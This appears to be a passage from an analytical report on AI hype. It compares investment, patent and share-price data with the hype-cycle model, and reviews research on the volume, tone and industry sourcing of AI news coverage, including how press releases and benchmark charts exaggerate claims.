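Total AI investment in this table fell by 44 percent between 2021 and 2023. Mergers and acquisitions fell by more than half, and private investment by 28 percent. Rising interest rates are a likelier cause than disappointment with AI, although the fall resembles the trough of a hype cycle. Central banks raised rates steeply in 2022 and 2023, venture funding outside AI was also falling, and Gartner put generative AI at its peak in 2023. The recovery also differs from Fenn's drawing, in which the plateau lies below the peak. By 2025, investment was 61 percent above its 2021 level.

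There has been no comparable recorded fall in AI patents. Patent offices granted 3,866 in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024, an average increase of about 29 percent a year. Growth from 2023 to 2024 was only 8.2 percent. AI research papers increased by 6.3 percent in the same year, to about 258,000. In Campani and Vaglio's model, papers per year eventually peak and decline while patents level off. Slower growth in both could be the start of that pattern or just a slow year, and the latest patent data are from 2024.

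Venture funding figures are much more recent. Global funding across all industries reached a record $510 billion from January to June 2026, according to Riley (2026), in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half as AI boom*. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) put the first three quarters at $698.3 billion, twice the figure for the same period of 2025. AI received almost two-thirds of worldwide venture funding, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), and 82.7 percent of US deal value, according to Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*.

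Dominguez's title refers to the drop in deals, which fell 23 percent while funding doubled. The average deal was therefore about 2.6 times as large as a year earlier. Whether a researcher would report a boom or a decline depends on whether they counted dollars or deals. AI funding had been broader in 2025, when Stanford HAI counted 71 percent more newly funded AI companies than in 2024, although most of the money still went to a small number of deals.

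A few very large deals can also change the quarterly funding trend. Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026) gives a slightly lower total for the first three quarters, $679 billion. Subtracting the $510 billion for the first half leaves $169 billion for the third quarter, close to the $170.9 billion in Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). Funding averaged $255 billion a quarter in the first half, so it seems to have dropped by a third.

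The apparent fall in third-quarter funding came from the timing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's fundraising. Huxiu reports that the two companies took 43 percent of the first half's funding, and that no rounds that large took place in the third quarter. Without them, the first half averaged about $145 billion a quarter, and the third quarter was about 16 percent above that average.

The third quarter also makes the link between AI investment and interest rates look weaker. The US central bank raised rates that quarter, and the yield on ten-year government bonds ended it at 5.27 percent, yet investors made a record 27 deals of $1 billion or more. Their expectations of AI may have been high enough to outweigh higher rates, or some of them may not have been ordinary venture investors. Huxiu attributes 87.9 percent of the value of US AI venture deals to companies' own investment arms, and describes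 cloud providers that invest in AI developers and tie them to long contracts for computing. A provider that funds its own customer is partly buying future sales, so its investment is weaker evidence of what it expects the start-up to be worth.

### Whether the fall in AI shares is a trough

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The venture figures end in September, so they can't show whether private investors became more cautious as well.

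A share price can fall for several reasons. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, divide the price of an asset into two parts:

$$P_t = F_t + B_t$$

$F_t$ is the fundamental value, the cash that investors can reasonably expect the asset to produce, discounted to today. $B_t$ is the bubble, the part of the price that rests on the hope of selling to someone else for more. If investors become disillusioned with the technology and conclude that AI will earn less than they thought, $F_t$ falls. Even if their view of AI doesn't change, $F_t$ falls if interest rates rise, and $B_t$ can collapse if buyers stop expecting others to pay more.

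Nobody observes $F_t$ directly, so Wang and Chen recommend combining estimates of it with other checks, including price patterns, sentiment, and whether spending on data centres is paying for itself. They also warn against treating AI as a single asset. As of May 2026, they judged that the large suppliers of AI infrastructure had substantial revenue to support their valuations, while some private AI developers and application companies looked more like bubbles. They describe AI as a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". Their main precedent is the internet, which became central to the economy even though investors in the late 1990s paid far too much for many internet companies.

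Earlier falls in share prices suggest caution about treating such a fall as a sign of the trough. In August 2024, after the S&P 500 index had its biggest sell-off in two years, Fortune (2024) reported a growing sense that the generative AI bubble had begun to deflate. Private AI investment then more than doubled in 2025. That September, Fortune (2025) suggested that AI might be at the top of the hype cycle and about to plunge. It cited an estimate by the investor Harrison Kupperman that data centres planned for 2025 would need $40 billion a year in extra revenue just to cover depreciation, when AI was earning $15 billion to $20 billion. Record funding followed in 2026. That doesn't prove Kupperman's arithmetic wrong, because investors can keep paying for something that will never earn its cost. But the hype cycle was little help in dating the fall, since Fortune's reports had AI heading for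 the trough in 2024 and possibly at the peak a year later.

Linden and Fenn describe the trough as a stage when fewer than 5 percent of potential users have adopted a technology, so the autumn fall can't put generative AI as a whole there. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years, and that 70 percent of surveyed organisations used it in at least one business function. Use of AI agents, however, was still in single digits in nearly every business function in 2025. A fall in the value of companies that sell agents could be part of a trough for agents, if some of those companies also failed and customers were disappointed.

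### One curve and several series

The indicators don't have to move together for the theory of a single curve to survive. Suppose there is one shared level of expectations, $E(t)$. Each indicator $I_k$ would then follow it with its own scale $b_k$ and its own delay $\tau_k$, plus a term $z_k$ for everything else that moves it, such as interest rates or school holidays:

$$I_k(t) = b_k\,E(t-\tau_k) + z_k(t)$$

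All the series should have the same shape once a researcher has allowed for the delays and the outside causes. AI's series don't easily fit this pattern. In January 2023, Axios' *Generative AI's hype explosion* reported that AI and cryptocurrency had swapped places in Google searches over the previous twelve months. But corporate investment in AI fell during those months and again in 2023. It then almost tripled by 2025, the year Gartner moved generative AI into the trough.

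The hype curve could still fit if the fall in investment belonged to an older wave of AI and generative AI was only beginning a separate curve. That is plausible, as private investment in generative AI alone more than tripled in 2025, to $170.9 billion. But this explanation requires at least two curves, and analysts choose where one ends and the next begins after looking at the data.

It is more likely that there is no single level of expectations. Investors, students and corporate buyers want different things from AI and learn about it at different times. A company can be disappointed with its chatbot in the same month that an investor pays a record price for shares in the chatbot's maker. Averaging their expectations would give a middling number that describes neither of them.

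If researchers could adjust the delay and scale for each indicator to fit the data, fitting this equation would be as weak a test as fitting the two-curve formula to a single series. They would therefore have to fix the delays first. One delay is already set, because patent applications become public after 18 months.

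## How much AI news there has been, and in what tone

Newspaper archives go back much further than records of AI venture deals or Google searches, so they can show whether coverage has risen and fallen before. They also let researchers study its tone. But researchers have no standard way to count AI articles, and they agree even less on how to judge whether one is favourable.

### The New York Times since 1986

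*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) provides the longest detailed series on AI news coverage. Fast and Horvitz collected more than 3 million articles that the New York Times published between 1986 and 2016, and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, judged whether it was about AI, and rated how pessimistic or optimistic it was about AI's future on a five-point scale. Fast and Horvitz then calculated the percentage of each year's articles that discussed AI.

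That percentage fell from 1987, when an AI winter began, to its lowest point in 1995. It began climbing steeply in late 2009. The series begins too late to show how coverage grew during the boom of the early 1980s. For earlier years the newspaper supplies only abstracts, and Fast and Horvitz found just 40 from 1956 to 1986 that mentioned AI, the first in 1977. Interest picked up in the early 1980s, but 40 abstracts are too few to chart the trend.

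The tone of AI coverage did not follow its volume. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, so the AI winter shows up mainly as a lack of articles. However, the share of AI articles saying that the field was making too little progress did behave as the hype cycle predicts, peaking in 1988, seven years before coverage reached its low. Journalists seem to have reported the disappointment early and then moved on to other subjects.

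Garvey and Maskal (2020) studied coverage from 1956 to 2018 in the New York Times, Reuters, the Associated Press and several other outlets. They were testing the belief that negative coverage, with its imagery from the *Terminator* films, was to blame for public worry about AI. Most of the coverage was positive, according to the summary of their study in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024). We can't infer much from this about the 1980s boom or the winter after it, because an average over six decades mostly reflects the years with the most articles. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study by Brantner and Saurwein in which about 40 percent of all mentions of AI from 1991 to 2018 came from 2018 alone.

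Korneeva and Salge examined 2,543 New York Times articles from 1980 to 2020 and found that AI coverage increased sharply in the mid-2010s. Fast and Horvitz, who studied the same newspaper, placed the increase several years earlier. They can both be right if growth began in 2009 and then steepened. Korneeva and Salge also found mostly positive language, with little change over the forty years.

### The peak before ChatGPT

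Vicsek and colleagues counted articles from 2010 to 2024 in the online editions of the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal that the ProQuest database listed as having AI as a main subject. There were very few until 2015, after which the number rose to a peak in 2019, declined unevenly, and surged in 2023 after the launch of ChatGPT. During the dip, from July 2021 to June 2022, the three newspapers together published only 208 articles with AI in the title or first paragraph, about four a week.

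Coverage peaked at a different time in other outlets. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage in the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo declined after 2018, and suggested that 2018 was the peak of the hype cycle. Nguyen and Hekman's data ended in May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the decline turned out to be a pause of a few years.

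AI coverage in the technology press also dipped, reaching a low in 2020 between jumps in January 2016 and November 2022. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (Jain and Ranganathan, 2025) covers 22,230 articles from ten sites, including TechCrunch, Wired and The Verge. Jain and Ranganathan collected the articles each site had filed on its AI page. This avoided having to choose search words, but some of the 2016 jump may have come from editors using the AI label more.

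Disappointment is one possible reason for the dip, and Vicsek and colleagues found more disappointment rhetoric than hype rhetoric in the articles from 2021 and 2022. Another is the pandemic, which took up a great deal of newspaper space in 2020 and may have drawn reporters away from AI. Article counts alone can't separate the two explanations.

### Raw counts and shares

Fast and Horvitz measured AI's share of all articles, whereas Vicsek and colleagues counted articles. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Here is an invented news site that expands quickly over four years:

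| Year | All articles | AI articles | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 12,000 | 240 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 300 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 30,000 | 360 | 1.2% |

The number of AI articles rises every year, so a researcher who counts them will report steady growth. A researcher who uses the share will report a peak in year 2, followed by a fall of 40 percent. If $A_t$ is the number of AI articles in year $t$ and $N_t$ the number of all articles, the share is

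$$s_t = \frac{A_t}{N_t}$$

and it rises only when AI articles grow faster than the site's total output.

The error can go the other way when a newspaper is shrinking. If it prints 200 AI articles out of 10,000 one year and 150 out of 5,000 the next, the count drops by a quarter while the share rises from 2 to 3 percent. Judged by the count alone, AI coverage would seem to be entering a trough.

For studying agenda setting, AI's share of all news stories is usually a better measure than the raw number of AI stories, because people read a limited number of stories and AI competes with everything else in the news. The raw number is a better measure of how much a person who follows AI closely could find to read. The 2019 peak in the three American dailies is in raw numbers, so the decline after it would show a fall in AI's prominence only if AI's share of the papers' total output also fell.

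*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that articles about AI's risks rose from 0.31 percent of Wall Street Journal articles in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, with an especially sharp increase after 2022. AI news as a whole must therefore have made up at least 7.70 percent of the newspaper's articles in 2025. By most standards, that is enough coverage for "massive-scale hype", but whether it was hype depends on the language of the articles.

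### Coverage after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared AI coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage in the six months after. They chose 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India, because these have far more readers than the newspapers most earlier studies used. Their final set had 5,846 articles mentioning AI.

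The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Ryazanov and colleagues call this a tenfold rise in their abstract, but those averages give just over sixfold. Mentions of AI per article also rose, from 8.8 to 11.8 on average, so total mentions grew about 8.6-fold. Some of the growth may be due to finding the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, but that bias alone is unlikely to produce a sixfold rise.

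News about generative AI came in bursts. Xian and colleagues collected 24,827 English-language articles from 703 outlets. In their data, articles about companies' products spiked in February 2023, just after Google introduced its chatbot Bard and Microsoft relaunched its Bing search engine. Articles on regulation and security spiked in May, after the White House met with technology executives. A researcher with only a few months of data could easily mistake the gap between two bursts for the end of a wave of coverage.

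At the ten technology sites Jain and Ranganathan studied, output rose from roughly 155 articles a month between 2016 and ChatGPT's release to more than 400 a month afterwards. It peaked in May 2024 and was lower in June and July, the last two months of data. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. Coverage in that period peaked in October 2024 and January 2025 and gradually declined towards the middle of 2025. One year of data is too little to show whether that decline was unusual.

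Much larger collections come from GDELT, a project that automatically indexes online news around the world. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) used it to find 178,172 article URLs from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Its search terms came from the most common phrases in New York Times articles containing "A.I." or "Artificial Intelligence". Terms from one American newspaper may work less well for outlets in other countries.

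Another GDELT collection has 1.1 million articles from November 2022 to June 2026, or about 25,000 a month. Every article had to contain both a generative AI term and some sign that it concerned policy, so the total is not a count of all AI news. Regulation appears as a theme in 16.6 percent of the articles, but the filter affects that figure because the theme's keywords overlap with the words used to select articles. The collection ends before AI shares fell in autumn 2026, so it can't show how coverage changed then.

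### How researchers measure tone

Vicsek and colleagues had three trained graduate students code each article for whether it stressed AI's benefits or its costs. They checked the students against one another with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is how often coders disagree and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The students generally scored above 0.80, which is high.

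Fast and Horvitz's online workers agreed 70 percent of the time on whether a text was optimistic or pessimistic, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. If 70 percent of all ratings were optimistic, two workers guessing in that proportion would agree 58 percent of the time, so the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$, would be 0.42. If the 70 percent agreement rate describes pairs of workers, the observed disagreement, $D_o$, is 0.30, and alpha would be only about 0.29. Averaging three ratings removes some of the noise, and random errors are unlikely to produce a trend over thirty years, but the result for any single paragraph is unreliable.

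The results also depend on how the workers' answers are combined. For articles about military uses of AI, Fast and Horvitz could count a paragraph if one worker voted for it, which caught every real case but was wrong about 19 percent of the time, or require two votes, which was never wrong but missed 41 percent of the real cases. The one-vote rule therefore flags about twice as many paragraphs. They chose the one-vote rule, so their figures for specific worries are probably somewhat high.

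Word lists take much less work. A program counts how many of an article's words appear on a list of positive or negative terms. It would probably mark down "AI detects deadly cancers that doctors miss", although this is good news about AI. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026) applied word lists to 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets and found that emotional tone declined by 0.031 standard deviations a year. That is about a fifth of a standard deviation over the whole period, too little for a reader to notice. Scores from a separate list of words about the future became slightly more positive over the same years, mainly because of centrist outlets.

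The decline in tone may not have much to do with AI. Rozado's *The Increasing Negativity and Emotionality of News Media Headlines* found that the tone of 23 million American headlines on all subjects became more negative between 2000 and 2019. If that trend continued, AI articles could have become more negative along with the rest of the news. Paluch would have needed to compare them with articles on other subjects to know whether this happened.

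Language models take context into account, so they can avoid some of the mistakes that word lists make. Xian and colleagues and Jain and Ranganathan both used versions of the language model RoBERTa trained on tweets. The model classifies tweets correctly a little over 70 percent of the time, but it may do worse on news articles, which are longer and express opinions less directly. In Jain and Ranganathan's results, articles were on average 67 percent positive in April 2024 but more than half negative in July. Such a large change in three months may partly reflect measurement error as well as a change in the news.

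Newer models do better in some tests. In *Trends in the psychedelic renaissance*, a study of news about psychedelic drugs, a large language model's scores closely matched the average of 29 human raters, and the model was more consistent than they were. But a model can be consistently wrong, and its ratings depend on its instructions. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) scored 2.06 million science news articles. It found that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rated more of them positive when the researchers left out their definitions of positive, negative and neutral.

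### Why studies of the same years disagree

| Study | Period | Material and method | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues | January 2018 to November 2023 | Articles, RoBERTa | 66% neutral, 28% positive |
| Paluch | 2018 to 2024 | Articles, word lists | Slight decline |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | June 2022 to May 2023 | Sentences with danger-related language, two human coders | AI is the danger in about a third before ChatGPT, two-thirds after |
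| Jain and Ranganathan | 2006 to July 2024 | Averaged sections of articles, RoBERTa | Mostly positive; positive and negative both up since 2022 |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | August 2024 to July 2025 | Headlines, sentiment analysis | 18.3% positive, 5.1% negative |

These studies measure different things. An article can use cheerful language throughout and still warn that AI helps criminals. Counting frightening words can also be very misleading. Ryazanov and colleagues found that before ChatGPT, AI was the source of the danger in only about a third of the sentences with danger-related language. In the others, AI was protecting people from a danger or was not clearly presented as either a threat or a protection. The share presenting AI as the source later rose to about two-thirds, which is much better evidence of growing alarm than a word count would be. Danger-related language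 also spread from 37.7 to 44.8 percent of articles.

The choice of outlets matters at least as much. About one in eight articles in Xian and colleagues' sample came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. These services belong to a group of local and specialised American outlets that scored 0.15 higher than the national newspapers on a tone scale from −1 to 1. The average for the whole sample was about 0.22, so removing the press releases could lower it noticeably.

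Political leaning has a similar effect. A study of 7,840 articles from 2019 to 2021, reported in PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence*, found that liberal outlets were more negative about AI than conservative ones. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, benefits outweighed costs in 46 percent of articles and costs outweighed benefits in 37 percent. But nearly half of the articles came from the Wall Street Journal, the most favourable to AI of the three papers. If each paper counted equally, the figures would be about 42 and 40 percent.

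Two studies of AI headlines reached opposite results about their tone. In *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, positive headlines outnumbered negative ones by more than three to one. *The guarded engagement loop* describes a global study in which negative headlines outnumbered positive ones, with about 24 percent negative in richer countries. Most headlines were neutral in both studies, so a modest number of optimistic or worried ones could reverse the result. Two of the five main themes in *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* were stocks and market forecasts, which suggests a lot of financial news. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which looks at the lessons in stories, describes a "cautionary bias" in North American coverage.

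A sentiment program could score an article as negative, neutral or positive and still miss part of what readers take from it. João Magalhães and Rik Smit read AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found a recurring message of "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI will certainly change society but nobody knows how. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Magalhães argues that this message, though not plain hype, served the interests of big technology companies because it left little room for people who want to resist the technology.

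### Which pattern fits the counts

Since 1986, AI coverage has come in repeated waves, and the later ones have been larger. The fall from 1987 to 1995 lasted too long to be noise in a steady upward trend, and the growth after 2009 rules out a permanent fall. A single hype cycle with a peak in the late 1980s and a trough in the mid-1990s doesn't fit well either, because coverage then grew, dipped around 2020 and surged again instead of settling at a moderate level.

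Most of these series count AI as a whole, so they can't show whether expert systems, deep learning and generative AI each had its own hype cycle. Steady growth with one interruption would fit a series beginning in 2010 about as well as repeated waves would.

Tone fits the hype cycle less well than volume does. Complaints about slow progress increased at the start of the AI winter, but most studies find coverage more positive than negative in both good and bad years for AI. After ChatGPT's release, warnings about AI increased along with attention to it, but many did not express disappointment. For example, an article warning that criminals can use AI to commit convincing fraud implies that the technology works.

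The counts also show no trough in coverage of generative AI through 2025. Technology sites published less about AI in June and July 2024, and AI headlines became less frequent in mid-2025, but both declines had lasted only months when the data ended. Articles about AI's risks made up a far larger share of the Wall Street Journal in 2025 than before ChatGPT.

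## Stories supplied by companies with products to sell

Companies also supply AI news in ways less visible than the press releases Xian and colleagues collected. They decide when to announce a product, which reporters see it first and which executive answers questions, so a story in a reporter's own words can still depend on the company for nearly all its facts.

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) provided the first well-known figures on industry's role in AI coverage, based on eight months of reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about an industry product, announcement or initiative. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Industry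 also supplied 33 percent of the unique sources in the articles, almost twice academia's share and six times the government's. Journalists often repeated companies' claims about the value of AI and rarely asked whether an AI product was the best solution to the problem.

To show that AI coverage is unusually dependent on industry, researchers would need to compare these percentages with the same figures for other subjects, such as medicine or energy. Most news about cars also concerns car makers' products, and in 2018 most people encountered AI as a feature of a product for sale.

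Later studies found similar patterns elsewhere. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a Canadian study that found newspapers treated AI more as business news than as science and quoted very few critics. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found that most reported coverage with positive evaluations of AI and an economic slant. Companies weren't the only influence, though. Weili Wang and colleagues found that AI coverage in Britain, China and India between 2011 and 2022 reflected each country's priorities and fears.

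Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined New York Times articles about AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 percent worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5 percent of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that reporters called company staff "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", as if experts normally worked at companies.

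The figures of 33 percent in 2018 and 67 percent in 2024 don't establish that industry's share doubled. Brennen and colleagues counted distinct sources in six British outlets, while Barakat counted people quoted in one American newspaper and doesn't say how many articles the sample contained. By 2024 a few companies had also built the systems in the news, and their staff knew things about them that outsiders didn't.

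Industry sourcing doesn't guarantee favourable coverage. *The Many Morals of AI* describes a cautionary bias in North American stories, although the bias shrank substantially once the researchers allowed for the negative tone of North American news in general. Researchers have to record both the sources and the tone of each article to see whether the two are related.

### Sources and tone in 208 articles

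Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether each of the 208 articles from the dip in coverage between July 2021 and June 2022 cited an invested source, meaning a person with a stake in the AI product under discussion. The Wall Street Journal published 100 of the articles, the New York Times 60 and the Washington Post 48. University researchers counted as invested if they were developing the product, because they too may want funding and be attached to their work.

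| Sources cited | Articles | Costs dominate | Neither dominates | Benefits dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 21% | 8% | 71% |
| Invested sources and others | 115 | 32% | 22% | 46% |
| No invested source | 41 | 71% | 17% | 12% |

A quarter of the articles (52) relied on invested sources alone, and 80 percent cited at least one. Without those 52, benefits dominate in 37 percent of articles instead of 46 percent, and costs dominate in 42 percent instead of 37 percent. So the sample leaned towards benefits only because of this vendor-sourced coverage.

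The balance of benefits and costs also varied with the kind of person cited. Benefits dominated in 51 percent of articles that cited someone from a company and 43 percent of those that cited an outside expert. Costs dominated in 56 percent of the 32 articles that cited a former company employee, 63 percent of the 35 that cited a politician or official, and seven of the eight that cited an activist. These groups overlap because an article can cite more than one kind of person.

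Vicsek and colleagues found that costs dominated in 21 percent of vendor-only articles, and that in these articles the journalists had stated their own objections. The share was highest at the New York Times, at 38 percent, compared with 7 percent at the Wall Street Journal.

Articles citing only invested sources were also almost four times as likely as those citing only other sources to include statements that the future would be better than the present. Optimism about a product differs from hype rhetoric, which uses the language of revolution and superlatives. Most of the 208 articles contained neither hype nor disappointment rhetoric, and disappointment was more common than hype. Hype rhetoric tended to take up one or two sentences, usually connected to an industry figure with a stake in the product. Disappointment sometimes took up a whole article, such as a New York Times piece on the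 failed ambitions for IBM's AI system, Watson.

The Wall Street Journal's coverage was favourable, but it used no more hype rhetoric than the other two papers and published several articles attacking AI hype. Its favourable stories mostly described products that worked and the money they made or saved, so a reader could come away with a good opinion of AI but modest expectations of it.

### Why the gap is not the effect of the sources

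Benefits dominated in 71 percent of articles with only invested sources and 12 percent of articles with none. That difference of 59 percentage points is too large to be chance in samples of this size. But the articles also differ in other ways, so quoting a vendor may not account for the whole gap.

Differences between newspapers could explain part of the 59-point gap between vendor-only articles and articles without a vendor, but at most half. Benefits dominated in 58 percent of the Wall Street Journal's articles and 29 percent of the Washington Post's. If sources made no difference within any one paper, the gap would be at most 29 points, even if every vendor-only article came from the Journal and every article without a vendor came from the Post.

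The subject of the story could account for much more. An article about a new product will usually quote the company that makes it, and one about police misuse of face recognition may not. Imagine that benefits dominate in 70 percent of product stories and 15 percent of all other stories, whoever the reporter quotes. If $p$ is the share of product stories in a group of articles, benefits dominate in a share

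$$B = 0.70\,p + 0.15\,(1-p)$$

of the group. With $p$ at 95 percent among vendor-only articles and 5 percent among articles without a vendor, the formula gives 67 and 18 percent. That is a gap of about 50 points, even though in this invented case the choice of sources has no effect on tone.

A story's angle can also affect whether an invested source appears in it, because a company is likely to give an interview for a friendly profile and refuse one for an investigation. A vendor's praise for its own product is also part of the article that the coders read, so some link between source and tone is almost automatic.

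Vendors may still influence coverage. A fairer test would take one product launch that many outlets covered and compare the articles that included an outside expert with those that didn't. The subject would then be the same, though the outlets would still differ. Vicsek and colleagues could have come closer to this with their own data by comparing articles on the same kind of subject within each newspaper, although dividing their groups of 52 and 41 articles this way would soon leave very few to compare.

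### From company claim to news story

Coverage of a major product often begins with a briefing under embargo, in which reporters get information early and promise not to publish before a set time. The embargo gives them time to read a technical document and ask questions, and it also lets the company choose who gets the story first. Outside experts may not have seen the product, so a reporter who waits for an independent test will publish after everyone else. Scott Brennen, the British study's lead author, noted in the Oxford press release that news organisations had been cutting specialist science and technology reporting, which leaves fewer people able to judge a claim without help.

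The next step is a demonstration, and ChatGPT's public release served as one, according to *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026). Bareis examined the websites of six chatbots, statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. OpenAI's page invited people to ask ChatGPT anything, and it answered in fluent, often witty prose. Bareis argues that this made ChatGPT look like a source of knowledge, although it also invented facts. Meta had released BlenderBot, a chatbot with similar faults, in August 2022, and it flopped.

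Bareis attributes ChatGPT's success largely to presentation and the excitement around it, and gives too little weight to the simpler explanation that people found ChatGPT more useful. Bareis also defines hype as exaggerated and implausible from the start, so the study can't test whether some of the grand claims were accurate.

A demonstration is often followed by a chart of scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. Researchers led by the Oxford Internet Institute examined 445 of these tests and concluded that they routinely oversell what AI systems can do, according to OODA Loop's *AI’s capabilities may be exaggerated by flawed tests, according to new study*. The settings matter too. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 40 percent of the time, and a company gives it five independent tries and counts any success, its score is

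$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$$

A chart could show 40 percent or 92 percent for the same model, and both figures would be correct. Someone with one chance to get an answer right needs the lower figure, while the higher one is more useful to a programmer who can check each attempt automatically. Tests can also understate a model's abilities, for example if the model lacks tools it would have in normal use.

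Strong wording may already be in the technical paper before a press officer sees it. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* objects that researchers described AlphaZero, a game-playing program, as "superhuman" and as working "without human knowledge", when people who understood the game had built it. The objection to the second phrase is reasonable, because readers could think that nobody had told the program the rules. But "superhuman" accurately described how well AlphaZero played, so a reporter who cut all strong wording would also cut some true statements.

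Everything-PR's *AI Launch Claims Study* (2026) reports that Virgo PR, a public relations firm, audited 12 AI launch announcements. All 12 described what the product could do, but only four named a user outside the company. The sample is so small that, even if Virgo PR had picked the announcements at random, the true share naming an outside user could be anywhere from about 10 to 65 percent. A named user is also weak evidence, since the company chooses which customer to name.

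Researchers have studied press releases about health science more thoroughly than those about AI. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) cites several studies that found a significant tendency for press releases to sensationalise research. Researchers pair each press release with the scientific article it describes and compare the strength of the claims, for example whether "is linked to" has become "causes". The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, reported in 2014 on a study of university press offices in which the vast majority of exaggerations reappeared in the news. A similar study of AI would compare the claims in a company's technical report, its announcement and the resulting news articles.

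The last step is rewriting the press release as news, and this happened to the British study of AI coverage too. Brennen and colleagues wrote that a "plurality" of sources came from industry, meaning more than from any other group. The Oxford Internet Institute put "dominated by industry and industry sources" in its headline. The trade site Journalism.co.uk then ran the story as *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry*, turning a count of sources into a judgment about their influence. The article also repeats, almost word for word, the press release's line that journalists rarely acknowledge debates over AI's effects.

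The Oxford press office also changed the meaning of a number. It turned the finding that 33 percent of the different sources came from industry into a statement that a third of articles "were based on industry sources". The first figure doesn't determine the second. Suppose ten articles cite 30 people, ten of them executives, so a third of the sources come from industry. If one long trade fair report quotes all ten executives, only one article in ten uses an industry source. If each article quotes one executive and two other people, every article uses one.

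A press release also exaggerated the study of 208 articles. Corvinus University of Budapest headlined its release *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology itself* (2026), but Vicsek and colleagues measured how newspapers described AI, not how those descriptions affected its future. The release also calls the New York Times the most critical of the three papers, while the study found that the Washington Post was. Neither university was selling an AI product, so this kind of exaggeration doesn't require a commercial motive. Press officers want coverage, and bolder claims are more likely to get it.

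Journalists also add excitement of their own. Bareis found that the New York Times used the image of a battle between technology giants more than the companies' chief executives did. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, told the newspaper that talk of a "race" sometimes worried him. In a well-known story, the Times reporter Kevin Roose published a long conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft probably would not have wanted this publicity, but the story kept people talking about chatbots.

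Bareis selected the 86 articles from 866 search results because they dealt with what chatbots could do. The articles show how such stories work but can't be used to estimate what proportion of the newspaper's AI coverage had these features.

### What hype does inside newsrooms

News organisations can also have a stake in AI, because they buy and build AI products and sign contracts with AI companies. In *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, Seth Lewis, Rodrigo Zamith and Jon Benedik Bunquin classify the effects of hype on journalism by whether they involve status and meaning or money and staff, and whether they are internal to the profession or outward-facing.

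In a newsroom, hype raises the status of people who can present themselves as AI experts, and also of people who make a point of resisting it. It also affects budgets. Lewis and colleagues cite research at the Associated Press, where staff found it easier to get approval and resources for their work if they called it an "AI project". A manager who has paid for such projects has some reason to hope that the technology works as well as promised.

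News organisations send outsiders signals about AI through their reporting and by showing off their own use of it. Lewis and colleagues summarise a study by Chen and colleagues of Chinese news about ChatGPT, which found that reporters repeatedly used technology companies and executives as sources, especially at outlets that depend on the market. Hype also encourages partnerships. The Wall Street Journal and Axios are among the news organisations that have worked with OpenAI.

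The last effect they describe is that hype makes journalists reconsider what their job is. Some have pushed back. Unions have negotiated limits on automation and on the use of journalists' work, and the BBC publicly criticised AI companies after finding errors in chatbots' summaries of its stories. In China, journalists worried about their independence sought approval to report critically on companies that might become their employers' AI partners.

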